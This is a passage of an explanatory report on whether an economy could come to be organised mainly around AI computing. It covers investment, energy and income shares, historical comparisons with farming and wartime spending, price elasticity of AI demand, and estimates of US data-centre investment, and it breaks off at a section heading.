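# Whether an economy could come to be organised around computing, and who would control it

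## What it would mean for an economy to be organised around computing

Artificial intelligence (AI) runs on compute, a word that means both the capacity to carry out calculations and the amount of calculation that machines perform. Companies and governments are putting money, electricity, materials, data and skilled work into supplying it. The result may be one more large industry, or it may be an economy in which computing is the main thing that people invest in, power and earn from, as farming once was. An economy can be organised around computing in one sense and not in another, so judging how likely this is requires a precise definition.

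### Data centres, training and inference

The unit of calculation is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one basic step of arithmetic. FLOP/s is the number of these steps per second. An AI model is a very large set of numbers that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training is the calculation that produces the model. Computers compare the model's outputs with examples or a score, adjust the numbers slightly, and repeat this an enormous number of times. Inference is the calculation done each time someone uses the finished model. A developer pays for training before the model has any customers, while the cost of inference grows with use.

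Both happen mainly in data centres, which are buildings or campuses of servers with a power supply and cooling. *Energy demand from AI*, from the intergovernmental International Energy Agency (IEA), breaks down how data centres use electricity. Servers, the computers that process and store data, take around 60% on average in a modern centre. Many servers used for AI contain graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many simple calculations at once. Storage systems take about 5% and networking equipment up to 5%. Cooling varies most, from about 7% in an efficient centre of the largest type to over 30% in a less efficient one that an ordinary company runs for itself. Batteries and backup generators are kept for power cuts and rarely run. A few companies known as hyperscalers, including Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, own most of the large centres. Data centres also handle email,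 video and bank records, so figures for data centres cover more than AI.

Power is the rate at which a machine uses electricity at one moment, in watts, and energy is the total it uses over a period, in watt-hours. *Measuring electricity*, from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), gives the example of a 40-watt bulb that uses 200 watt-hours in five hours. A gigawatt is a billion watts, and a terawatt-hour is a trillion watt-hours. A data centre that drew one gigawatt continuously would use 8.76 terawatt-hours in a year. If it drew a gigawatt for only half of the hours, it would use half the energy but still need a power line with the same capacity.

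### Three shares

The investment share is the part of a year's output that goes into building computing systems and their supply, including the chip factories and power stations that exist to serve them. The energy share is the part of electricity, or of all energy, that computing uses. Anyone who quotes it has to say which, because vehicles and furnaces burn a lot of fuel that never becomes electricity. The income share of compute is the part of national income that goes to the owners of computing systems. Its usual counterpart is the labour share, which people receive as wages and other earnings from work.

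Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* puts investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking at 1.4% of US GDP (the value of a year's output) in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7%. The IEA estimates that all data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024.

A number of this kind depends on which spending is counted. US national accounts do not separate AI from other computing, so Epoch AI, a research group, extends the 2015–2022 trend in spending on computers and attributes everything above the trend to AI. It adds data-centre construction from the Census Bureau. It makes its own estimate for networking because the official series mixes data-centre switches with telecoms equipment. The count has no separate entry for power stations or chip factories, which makes it narrower than the investment share defined above.

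The three shares can differ widely. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, computing systems do most of the work, and their owners receive 80 units of income. The owners spend 10 on new computing systems and 70 on houses, food and other things for themselves. Everyone else receives the remaining 20 and lives on it. The income share of compute is then 80% and the investment share 10%. Timber, farmland and building sites still go mostly to people, although the owners of the computing systems do most of the spending.

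Now suppose a government wants computing systems built as fast as possible. Many of the systems are unfinished, so their owners receive only 30 units, all of which they reinvest. The state taxes and borrows another 30 from workers and landowners and invests that too. The investment share is then 60%, while the income share is 30%, and 40 units remain for everyone to live on.

Computing's share of energy use can differ from its share of income and investment. In an economy where electricity is cheap and the whole supply costs 4 out of every 100 units of output, computing could use 60% of the electricity at a cost of 2.4 units. Its owners might receive 16 units of income and reinvest half.

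| Invented economy | Investment share | Energy share | Income share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich owners who consume | 10% | 35% | 80% |
| State building drive | 60% | 20% | 30% |
| Cheap electricity | 8% | 60% | 16% |

A short identity links investment to income:

investment share = (income share × fraction of that income reinvested) + money from everyone else, as a share of output

This gives 0.80 × 0.125 + 0 = 0.10 for the rich owners and 0.30 × 1 + 0.30 = 0.60 for the building drive. So even if we expect the owners of compute to receive most of the income, we can't predict much about where resources will go without also predicting what those owners will want to buy.

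### What gives way

The shares are totals, so they do not show whether computing took resources from other uses. A fourth test, the displacement test, is which use, if either, gives way when computing and another use compete for the same power line, worker or loan. For example, an electrician wiring a data centre cannot wire a housing estate in the same week. The housebuilder may pay more, wait or give up, or the data-centre company may. Alternatively, enough people may train as electricians that both projects get built after a few years.

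The IEA warns that if the electricity sector does not expand fast enough, growth in data centres could hold back electrification or manufacturing growth, or make electricity bills less affordable. Its *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that where grid connections are slow, developers plan to build gas-fired generation on their own sites, though many of these projects are at an early stage. A data centre that generates its own power does not displace a factory waiting for the same grid connection. However, competition may shift to gas turbines, for which buyers already wait several years.

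Data centres use a small share of the world's electricity, but they can strain a region's grid and displace a good deal of other use there. This is because, as the IEA points out, they cluster in particular places, unlike electric vehicles.

### "Primarily" means more than half

An economy is primarily organised around computing, by a stated measure such as output, when computing makes up more than half of that measure. Requiring only that computing be the largest single use would be a looser standard and a less stable one, because the ranking depends on how finely the other uses are divided. At 20% of output, computing might rank first if food, housing and transport are counted separately, but second if all household needs are counted together. A share above half is larger than all other uses combined, so computing ranks first however they are divided.

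Two historical cases show how demanding that standard is. The first is farming. In *How important was agriculture before and during the Industrial Revolution?*, Shaw-Taylor (2024) estimates that 78% of men in England and Wales worked in farming in 1381, 64% in 1601, 47% in 1701 and 11% in 1911. The first figure is based on poll-tax returns. Those for the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries are based on wills and inventories, corrected because farmers were 20 times as likely as labourers to leave one. Measured by men's work, the economy was therefore primarily a farming one until some time in the seventeenth century.

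Measured by output, England may not have been a mainly agricultural economy even in the Middle Ages. Broadberry, Campbell and van Leeuwen (2011), in *The Sectoral Distribution of the Labour Force and Labour Productivity in Britain*, include women in their estimates and find that farming in 1381 occupied 59.8% of workers but produced 45.2% of output, so the average farm worker produced about three-quarters as much value as the average worker overall. The employment figure assumes that women did 30% of all work; using the 16.8% in the poll-tax returns instead raises it to about 64%. The output figure is less certain because it comes from projecting later accounts backwards with series of prices and production, so a result only five points below half is weak evidence. By 1522, farming's share of output had fallen to 39.1%, while it still occupied 58.1% of workers.

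A high share of workers in farming was also a sign of how little each of them could produce. England and Wales had their last major famine in 1597–98, when around 64% of men worked in farming. Shaw-Taylor puts the deaths at one to two per cent of the population. A century later, the share of men in farming was far lower. When harvests failed in the 1690s, about a tenth of the people of Scotland and France died, but apparently nobody in England starved. Farming's share of workers fell as it became better at feeding people, so a large share can reflect the difficulty of producing something as much as the demand for it.

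The comparison with farming is imperfect because farming's share of output included farm workers' wages, while the income share of compute counts only what goes to the owners of the systems. The closest counterpart to compute's share in a farming economy would be the share that went to land rent.

Rich industrial countries have moved their resources fastest in wartime. *The economics of World War II* (Harrison, 1998) puts US military spending at 1% of national income in 1939 and 42% in both 1943 and 1944. *Which War Saw the Highest Defense Spending?* (Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, 2020) gives a similar figure for those two years, more than 40% of GDP. *Federal receipts, outlays, surplus or deficit, and debt*, a table based on Treasury and budget-office data, shows a slightly lower peak for defence, about 38% in fiscal year 1944. Even total federal spending, including civilian programmes,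 reached only 42.7%, according to the *Introduction to the Historical Tables* that accompanies the US budget. The United States was therefore not primarily a war economy in the sense used here, even at the height of the Second World War. On Harrison's figures, several other powers were, with military shares that peaked at 55% in Britain, 61% in the Soviet Union, 70% in Germany and 76% in Japan, whose economy then collapsed.

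These peaks were brief. US defence spending had fallen to 5.5% of GDP by fiscal year 1947, while farming had employed more than half of English workers for centuries. The war also resembles the invented building drive in how the state paid for it. In fiscal year 1943 the US government took in less than a third of what it spent and borrowed the rest, and the tanks and aircraft it bought earned it no income.

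The displacement test gives a surprising result for the United States, where growth made room for military production. Harrison reports that output in 1944 was nearly twice its 1938 level, partly because the country had begun with a great deal of idle capacity. If 1938 output is set at 100 and 1944 output at 190, subtracting the 45% that went to the military at constant prices leaves about 105, slightly more than the whole economy produced in 1938. The Soviet Union moved 44% of its output from civilian to military use between 1940 and 1942 while the German invasion was shrinking its economy, so the resources had to come out of civilian use.

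The Soviet figures also depend on which prices are used. Weapons became cheaper during the war and food became more expensive, so the military burden looked far smaller at current prices than at prewar ones. Computing raises the same problem, because chips and servers keep improving and the quantity of computing grows faster than the spending on it. The investment and income shares are measured at current prices, so they show how much of an economy's money goes to computing, and they can stay flat while the number of calculations multiplies.

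### Three claims that are easy to run together

Computing could become a very large industry without becoming the main use of any resource. It could be worth trillions of dollars and still account for only a few per cent of investment. Growth by itself is weak evidence even that an industry is large. Shaw-Taylor finds that England and Wales had 57 times as many miners in 1851 as in 1600, while the farm workforce was only 1.7 times as large, but we can't tell mining's share of all work from that multiple without knowing how few miners there were in 1600.

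A stronger claim is that computing becomes the largest use of resources. Computing's shares of investment and energy use are direct evidence of this, and if either passes half, the economy is primarily organised around computing on that measure. Computing's share of income can't replace them, because the owners of computing could become rich and spend their income on houses and food.

A stronger and different kind of claim is that computing grows for its own sake without serving people. We can't tell from any of the shares whether this is true. Medieval farming took up most of the available workers, and it fed them. People might choose to put 60% of their electricity into computing because they value the medical advice, films and machine designs it produces. But a computing sector that used 2% of the electricity could serve nobody if its programs only traded with one another.

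Testing the claim requires tracking who finally uses the output over several years, because economies with identical accounts in the first year can develop very differently. Suppose the economy of 100 units raises its investment share from 10% to 60%, so that 60 units go to computing and consumption falls from 90 units to 40. If the new machines raise output by 10% a year and the share stays at 60%, consumption returns to 90 in the ninth year, when output passes 225, and keeps rising. If output grows by 3% a year, the recovery takes more than 27 years, and many of the people who gave up consumption would not live to see it. If the investment share instead rises with output, reaching 82% when output is 225, people still consume about 40 units because all the growth has gone into more machines.

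## Why spending on computing can rise as computing gets cheaper

Companies spend more on computing every year, even though each dollar buys more of it. Whether computing's share of an economy's spending grows depends on how fast purchases grow compared with how fast the price falls. If the price falls faster, computing's shares of investment and income can shrink while computers do more work, much as farming's share of output shrank.

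### How much compute there is, and what it does

The compute used to train the largest language models, the AI models that read and write text, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval: four- to sixfold), according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The cost of training has grown more slowly, at 3.5-fold a year, because chips have improved. These figures are estimates, since developers publish few themselves. The largest known training run Epoch AI lists produced Grok 4 (2025) and used about 5 × 10²⁶ floating-point operations.

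The world's stock of AI chips is growing more slowly than training runs are. Epoch AI measures the stock in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip that went on sale in 2022, and estimates that it tripled in 2025. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that pace, recent chips will make up most of the stock, and its growth will also settle near 2.5-fold a year. Training runs can't keep growing fivefold a year for long if the stock grows only half as fast. Developers can train for longer or use a larger share of the world's chips for one model, but both have limits.

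AI chips' performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023, after inflation, while the total performance of new chips has grown 2.5-fold a year. Spending on new AI chips has therefore grown by roughly 70% a year (2.5 / 1.49 ≈ 1.7). Performance per dollar has risen at a similar rate over a longer period. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, and Epoch AI calculates that it delivers roughly 200 times the performance, which is about 36 times as much per dollar.

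Training runs use only part of an AI developer's computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI's computing power rose about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. In 2025, about half of its compute went to inference and half to research and development. In 2024, research and development took the larger share, and most of that went to testing ideas on many smaller runs rather than to the final training of finished models. Using press reports, Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and training compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference. These splits may not hold for the whole industry, because Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025.

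### Why agents and long reasoning use more

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token takes a roughly fixed amount of calculation. A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers. If the answer is 300 tokens long and the working is 5,700, the model writes 20 times as many tokens as it would for the answer alone.

An agent is a program in which a model carries out a task in many steps, such as opening files, changing them, running a test and reading the result. Each step adds to the record the model must read at the next one. If an agent takes 40 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens, the model reads 1,000 tokens at the first step, 2,000 at the second and 40,000 at the last, for a total of 820,000. Providers avoid most of the repeated calculation by storing the results of earlier reading, and *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*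 (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that they charge far less for these stored tokens. The whole task still costs many times as much as a single question.

The heaviest users are increasing their use very quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a series of short analyses, reported in October 2026 that coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers, valued at the prices outside developers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. These researchers are unusual, since their employer makes the model and gains directly from faster research. But Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) finds that, more widely, demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. Hardware makers have responded to some extent. The capacity of the world's chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their raw computing power, measured in FLOP/s, grew 2.6-fold. Agents also depend heavily on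 memory and on communication between chips, so FLOP/s alone understates the improvement.

### Why one price falls while another rises

The cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's study of five benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) finds a fall of five- to tenfold a year. An older Epoch AI series shows falls of ninefold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance. The fastest declines came in the final year of that series, and Epoch AI was unsure they would last.

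Buyers' bills have not fallen as computing has become cheaper. Demirer and colleagues studied OpenRouter, a marketplace through which software developers reach hundreds of models, and found that the average price paid per token was roughly flat during 2025. It stayed near $1 per million tokens for text going into a model and ranged from about $2 to $4 for text coming out. Gundlach and colleagues report that the cost of running the newest models on benchmarks has risen three- to 18-fold a year, because the models are larger and reason at greater length.

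All of these can be true of the same market, as an invented task shows:

| Model that does the task | Price per million tokens | Tokens used | Cost of the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model, first year | $10 | 1,000 | $0.01 |
| Cheap model of equal quality, second year | $1 | 1,000 | $0.001 |
| New best model, second year | $10 | 20,000 | $0.20 |

The price of a given level of quality has fallen by 90%, and the best model's price per token hasn't changed. But doing the task with the best model now costs 20 times as much, so a buyer who always wants the best model faces rising bills.

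A model can also cost less to use than its list price suggests. Google charges the same price per token for Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, but Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, notes that Google describes Argon as using fewer tokens per turn. Argon is therefore cheaper for the same work.

Benchmark scores also leave out some of what buyers pay for. Demirer and colleagues find that open-source models, which any company with enough chips can run, cost about 90% less than closed models with the same measured intelligence. Yet open-source models handled only about a quarter of the tokens on OpenRouter in December 2025. Buyers may distrust them, or closed models may be better in ways the benchmarks don't measure. If closed models are better in such ways, the price of what buyers want has fallen by less than the benchmark series suggest.

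### The condition for spending to rise

The price elasticity of demand, written e, is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one per cent. If e is the same at every price, then

quantity = k × price^(−e)

where k stands for everything else that affects demand. Spending is price times quantity, so

spending = k × price^(1−e)

As the price falls, spending rises if e is above 1, because the exponent is then negative. Spending falls if e is below 1, because the exponent is then positive, and stays the same if e is exactly 1.

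| If the price halves | Quantity | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| e = 0.5 | 1.41 times | 0.71 times |
| e = 1 | 2 times | unchanged |
| e = 1.5 | 2.83 times | 1.41 times |

The same condition applies to the amount of compute in use. Suppose a better program halves the compute that each task needs, and providers pass the whole cost saving on to buyers. With e at 0.5, people buy 1.41 times as many tasks at half the compute each, so total compute falls by 29% instead of 50%. The rebound effect, a rise in use caused by greater efficiency, has cancelled about two-fifths of the compute saving. With e at 1.5, the rebound is larger than the saving, and total compute rises by 41%. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who described it for coal in 1865.

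When prices fall quickly, spending depends heavily on whether the price elasticity of demand is slightly above or slightly below 1. If prices fall 13-fold in a year, an elasticity of 1.1 would raise spending by 29%, while one of 0.9 would cut it by 23%.

A sector's share of spending also depends on incomes. If the quantity bought is proportional to income to the power of n as well, then

share of income spent = k × price^(1−e) × income^(n−1)

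so even with e below 1, the share can grow if purchases rise faster than income does.

### Farming and lighting

Farming's share of an economy tends to shrink as food becomes cheaper, because people eat only so much and spend much of the saving on other things. Farming's share of English output was already falling by 1522, and by 1911 farming employed only about one man in nine. Efficiency explains only part of the later fall, because by 1911 Britain was importing much of its food.

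Spending on lighting in the United Kingdom rose as light got cheaper, but by less than income did. *Seven Centuries of Energy Services* (Fouquet and Pearson, 2006) finds that light in 2000 cost less than a three-thousandth of its price in 1800, while each person used 6,500 times as much. Spending on light per person therefore roughly doubled. Income per person grew 15-fold over the same period, so the share of income spent on light fell to about a seventh of what it had been.

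Lighting's share rose for part of this period. *The Long Run Demand for Lighting* (2012), by the same two economists, estimates that the price elasticity of demand peaked at 1.7 and the income elasticity at 3.5 in the nineteenth century, and that both fell rapidly in the twentieth. While both were above 1, cheaper light and higher incomes each increased lighting's share. Gas and then electricity made light practical for uses that candles had served poorly, such as street lighting and evening work. Once most rooms and streets were lit, further price cuts increased use by less.

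The lighting figures also show that a history of falling prices and rising use can easily mislead, because whether e is above or below 1 depends on what else we think was changing. If we attribute the whole 6,500-fold rise in use to the fall in price, e is about 1.1. If we assume instead that people buy light in proportion to income, income explains a factor of 15, and e is about 0.76.

### What the estimates for AI can bear

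The same difficulty affects the growth figures for AI. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, April 2026) described usage as growing faster than compute costs were falling, and called this a "classic Jevons Paradox". Revenue has grown while prices fell. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later. The chip figures would imply an elasticity of about 2.3 if the 2.5-fold annual growth in computing power sold were purely a response to the 49% annual gain in performance per dollar. But over the same period the models improved, more people learned to use them, and investors paid for capacity ahead of demand. These changes all raise k, so they would have increased spending even at constant prices.

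Several companies on OpenRouter sell the same open-source model at different prices, which let Demirer and colleagues isolate the effect of price. A simple comparison gives an elasticity of 0.55, which is too low because better models tend to be both more expensive and more popular. Comparing offers of the same model raises the estimate to 1.08. Their preferred estimate, which also accounts for lasting differences between providers and daily changes in each model's popularity, is 1.11.

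That estimate is inconclusive. Its standard error of 0.22 implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.7 to 1.5. It also includes customers who switch sellers, which doesn't add to total use, so the elasticity for the whole market must be smaller. OpenRouter's software chooses the seller for some customers, partly by price, so some of the response is automatic. The economists conclude that falling prices probably don't raise total spending in the short run, but they don't rule it out in the long run, since firms may take time to decide what to use AI for.

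OpenAI's price cuts in the summer of 2026 came closer to an experiment. On 30 July it cut the list price of GPT-5.6 Luna, a small model for high-volume work, by 80%, and the price of the mid-sized GPT-5.6 Terra by 20%. Amazon Bedrock matched both cuts (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock announces up to 80% lower prices for OpenAI GPT‑5.6 models*, 2026). OpenRouter customers received a further 50% off from 27 July to 14 August, bringing the total discounts to 90% and 60%. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily use rose 13.8-fold for Luna and 5.6-fold for Terra, but only 1.1-fold for Sol, the largest model in the family, whose price did not change. Multiplying use by price gives spending of about 1.4 times its earlier level on Luna and 2.2 times on Terra, with implied elasticities of about 1.1 and 1.9.

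These elasticities are for single products, and most of the gain came from rivals. The two models' share of OpenRouter's tokens rose by 7.1 percentage points, 5.3 of which came from competitors. When the extra discount ended, the price of both models doubled, yet average daily use over the next six days was 38% higher than during the sale. Demand was evidently growing for reasons other than price, so it is hard to say how much of the earlier jump was due to the discount.

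Long-range scenarios rest on even weaker evidence. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (Kim, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) assumes price elasticities between 0.2 and 1.2 for AI computing in the United States, drawing on studies of internet services and Bitcoin. Varying the price elasticity within this range changes electricity demand by no more than 5%, while raising the income elasticity, which is also assumed, from 2.5 to 3.5 increases demand by about 150% by mid-century. But these runs hold the energy needed per calculation fixed, so the price has little room to fall and the price elasticity has little effect.

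### Whether demand will level off

An elasticity above 1 can't last forever. Suppose a service starts at 1% of an economy's output, e is 1.5 and incomes don't change. After the price had halved 14 times, spending on the service would exceed everything the economy produces. If the price fell 13-fold each year, that would take less than four years. So e has to fall towards 1 or below at some point, as it did for lighting. People disagree about how large computing will be by then.

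Demand for computing could level off early if consumers come to have enough of what it provides. In *Discussion*, a comment on an economic model of advanced AI, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) object to the assumption that people buy proportionally more of everything as they grow richer. People eventually have enough of some things and shift their spending towards others, such as healthcare, entertainment and education. Some AI services may already be near that point. On OpenRouter in December 2025, at least 90% of tokens came from models well below the best available. Users paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for work on search-engine rankings and $0.17 for translation. A firm that already translates all its documents won't need more translation if the price halves.

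The usual explanation is that cheaper and better models bring new uses. Demirer and colleagues offer some support. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an advanced model, mostly replaced the previous Sonnet, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was cheap and fast but less capable, seems to have added to total use. In *Jevons or Bust*, a16z, a venture-capital firm with money in the industry, observes that each apparent plateau in AI use has given way to a new high. But it was counting tokens, which can multiply without any rise in spending, and one new xAI model accounted for nearly all of the latest increase.

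A stronger reason to expect new demand is the size of the wage bill. Thompson and colleagues point out that many tasks would still cost far more to do with AI than with people. Halving the price of AI moves none of that work to AI while people remain cheaper, but once AI becomes cheaper, a whole category of work can move at once. The elasticity could therefore stay low for years and then jump, and an estimate based on today's customers wouldn't predict the jump. Some work has already moved. In a survey of 1,106 employed Americans by Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos, one in five said that AI now did work they had once given to a colleague or contractor. The figure counts people, so we can't tell how much work or money was involved.

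Prices may also stop falling before demand levels off. Thompson and colleagues show that the yearly gain in performance per dollar for ordinary microprocessors shrank from 48% in 1994–2004 to 8% in 2008–2013. Gains for AI chips have not slowed like this so far, but the chips face the same physical limits on making components smaller, and improvements in algorithms have limits too. If neither chips nor algorithms brought further savings, twice as much compute would cost about twice as much. Compute could then grow only as fast as buyers and investors were willing to increase their spending.

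## Capital, materials and labour going into data centres

Investment in computing has so far grown very quickly. Estimates of US investment in computing in 2026 range from about 1% to nearly 5% of GDP, mostly because they count different things.

### What each estimate counts

In the first quarter of 2026, businesses were spending $384 billion a year on computers and $58 billion a year on building data centres, according to data published with the Federal Reserve's *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (2026). The total is about 1.4% of US GDP, which is roughly $31 trillion, but it includes ordinary office computers. Computer spending was about $150 billion in 2023. Counting only the increase since then, plus all data-centre construction, puts AI spending at about 0.9% of GDP.

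Epoch AI's figure for the same quarter, 1.4%, is as large as the total for all computers and data centres, so it probably includes a good deal of ordinary computing. Estimates based on a trend can also be too low. Epoch AI points out that companies may be cutting back on their other computers, in which case AI accounts for more than the rise in spending.

The totals were higher by the third quarter. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) adds communications equipment to computers and data-centre buildings and puts the total at about 2.5% of GDP, or $840 billion a year. Subtracting the 2015–2022 trend leaves 1.3%. Mint reports that Goldman Sachs expects AI investment of 1.9% of GDP for 2026 as a whole. The bank also forecasts nearly 4% by the end of 2027, but that figure includes intellectual property as well as hardware, and it is the annual rate at the year's end, which is higher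 than the year's average when spending is rising.

Whether software is counted makes the largest difference to the total. Mint's *The AI boom is transforming the American economy beyond recognition* adds all software to Furman's categories and gets $1.5 trillion a year, nearly 5% of GDP. In early 2026 software alone came to more than $750 billion, according to Apricitas, an economics newsletter, and much of it has little to do with AI.

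Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, measures capital spending by company. He puts the hyperscalers' spending at 1.4% of GDP in 2025 and forecasts 3.1% in 2027, according to Asianet Newsable. These figures include data centres abroad and Amazon's warehouses, but leave out some of the capacity that the companies rent from others.

| Estimate | Period | What it counts | Share of US GDP |
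|---|---|---|---|
| Furman, above trend | Third quarter of 2026 | Computers, communications equipment and data-centre buildings, minus the earlier trend | 1.3% |
| Goldman Sachs, in Mint | 2026 | AI investment | 1.9% |
| Furman, total | Third quarter of 2026 | The same categories with nothing subtracted | 2.5% |
| Slok, in Asianet Newsable | 2027 | All capital spending by the hyperscalers | 3.1% |
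| Mint | Mid-2026 | Furman's categories plus all software | Nearly 5% |

CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth* gives a much larger number, citing Federal Reserve researchers for the claim that AI-related spending accounted for "roughly 20%" of GDP over a year. That can't be right, because on Furman's figures all private investment is less than 19% of GDP. The claim almost certainly comes from the Federal Reserve note by Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), which covers the same categories but estimates how much each contributed to GDP growth. Their combined net contribution averaged 0.58 percentage points over the four quarters to early 2026, which is a fifth of growth if the economy grew by about 2.9%.

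A small sector can supply most of an economy's growth. Fortune (2025) reported Furman's calculation that information-processing equipment and software made up 4% of GDP but 92% of GDP growth in the first half of 2025. If an economy grows from 100 to 101 while spending on these goods rises from 4 to 4.92, that spending accounts for 92% of the growth but less than 5% of the economy.

Even the growth figure shrinks when statisticians subtract imports, which they do because GDP measures domestic production. About three-quarters of a data centre's cost is computer equipment, most of it foreign. *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington*, in The Spokesman-Review, reports that Goldman Sachs economists concluded that AI investment had made "basically zero" difference to US growth in 2025. Furman assumes that 75% of the extra spending went on imports. In his simulation, which uses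 the Federal Reserve's model of the economy, the buildout alone had raised GDP by only 0.3% by late 2026.

The investment share therefore measures what American buyers spend, and is a much weaker guide to how many American workers and factories the buildout occupies. AI-related goods made up 23% of US imports in 2025, according to research reported by Axios (2026). Many of the computers come from Taiwan, Mexico and Malaysia. A single country can raise its investment share by importing machines, which the world as a whole cannot do.

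### Railways, highways and the AI projection

The largest projection comes from an economist at Columbia Business School. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, expects $10.3 trillion of US investment between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.63% of GDP a year. He starts from the cost of one 200-megawatt campus for training AI:

| Part of the campus | Cost |
|---|---|
| Building and cooling | $2.2 billion |
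| Extra power infrastructure | $0.4 billion |
| Computers and networking | $5.6 billion |
| Total | $8.2 billion |

That is $41 billion per gigawatt. He estimates that developers will complete 183 gigawatts by 2032, which at this price would cost $7.5 trillion. The other $2.8 trillion is spending before the end of 2032 on a further 118 gigawatts that will open later.

In an earlier draft from March 2026, Van Nieuwerburgh estimated the total at $8.2 trillion, or 2.8% of GDP a year, for 200 gigawatts of announced and planned capacity. The later estimate is higher mainly because it includes the unfinished projects. Both estimates depend on developers building what they have planned, but companies often announce more than they build.

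The March draft also compares the buildout with earlier ones:

| US building boom | Years | Average investment, share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Railways | 1865–1890 | 2.4% |
| Electrification | 1905–1925 | 1.1% |
| Interstate highways | 1956–1973 | 1.6% |
| Telecoms and fibre | 1996–2003 | 0.8% |
| AI, projected in September 2026 | 2025–2032 | 3.6% |

The September paper says the AI buildout would exceed the canal boom as well. But the earlier averages measure actual spending over periods of up to 25 years, while the AI figure is a forecast for eight years. Spending was about 1.4% of GDP in 2025 and may be 2.5% in 2026, so it would have to average about 4.2% over the remaining six years to meet the forecast. Slok's figures, which follow analysts' consensus forecasts, put hyperscaler spending at around 3% of GDP from 2027 to 2029, so developers and power companies would have to add a lot to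 reach 4.2%.

Spending on the AI buildout has already passed that of the telecoms boom. At 1.9% of GDP in 2026, it would be the largest buildout for a single new industry since the railways. It is still well below spending on American housebuilding, an old industry that reached 6.6% of GDP in 2005.

### What other users have lost

Other kinds of investment have shrunk while investment in computing has grown. Furman finds that private investment outside computing fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Over the past year, cost-adjusted spending on non-residential construction other than data centres and power fell by 13%, and factory building fell by 22%. Fortune (2026) reports a similar split in equipment for the last quarter of 2025, with computers and communications equipment up 61% and other equipment down 17%.

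In June 2026, annualised spending on data-centre construction was $21.5 billion higher than a year earlier, while spending on all other private construction was $101.6 billion lower. These figures don't show that computing caused the decline. Even if every extra dollar spent on data centres had been taken from other building, that would explain only about a fifth of the fall. Factory building probably fell partly because many of the chip factories that the US government subsidised are now finished.

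Borrowing to build data centres can also hold back other construction by raising interest rates. Kevin Warsh, who chairs the Federal Reserve, has named the hyperscalers' borrowing as one reason long-term rates have risen, and higher rates make houses harder to afford. In 2025 Furman guessed, "in very rough terms", that without the boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices would have produced enough extra growth in other sectors to make up for about half of what AI had supplied.

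The evidence is better for memory chips, because phones, game consoles and data centres all need them and factories can't expand quickly. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) finds that prices have risen for direct inputs to data centres, and that AI-related price rises have raised overall US inflation. How much memory prices have risen depends on the measure. Apricitas reported that they had more than tripled in a year, while an index of Korean export prices for the most common type rose by 28% in the year to May 2026. US importers paid 20% more for computers, peripherals and chips in August than a year earlier. These price rises also increase the investment share without adding any machines.

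The clearest case of a data centre displacing a factory comes from Mississippi, which was competing for an aluminium smelter with about 1,000 permanent jobs. Developers then announced a data centre near one of the proposed sites, close to Vicksburg, and it tied up the electricity that the smelter needed. The smelter went to Oklahoma, so the United States kept it even though Mississippi lost the jobs. Mint's account relies on one unnamed person who knew the operator's thinking, but it shows which resource was diverted and who lost it, which the construction totals can't show.

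The evidence on land is weaker. Didi Caldwell, a consultant who finds sites for heavy industry, told the newspaper that data centres were crowding out manufacturing by pushing up land prices. She sees many land deals, but we can't tell from her remark how many factories went elsewhere or were never built.

The supply of electricians has responded more quickly than the supply of memory chips. The Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond reports that data-centre construction is straining the local labour supply. Yet in and around Washington, D.C., the number of unionised electricians has nearly doubled in recent years, from 9,000 to 17,500. One of them, aged 23, left an entry-level computing job because he feared that AI would take it. Experienced electricians can earn $62 an hour before overtime, a wage that housebuilders have to compete with.

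Data centres may also create activity that wouldn't otherwise exist. *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2026) uses a shift-share design, which compares places by how exposed they already were to a nationwide trend. It finds lasting gains in jobs and in the number of businesses near data centres, along with higher house prices and, later, higher electricity prices. But some of the new workers may have come from other regions, so adding up the local gains could overstate the national gain.

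### How companies pay for it

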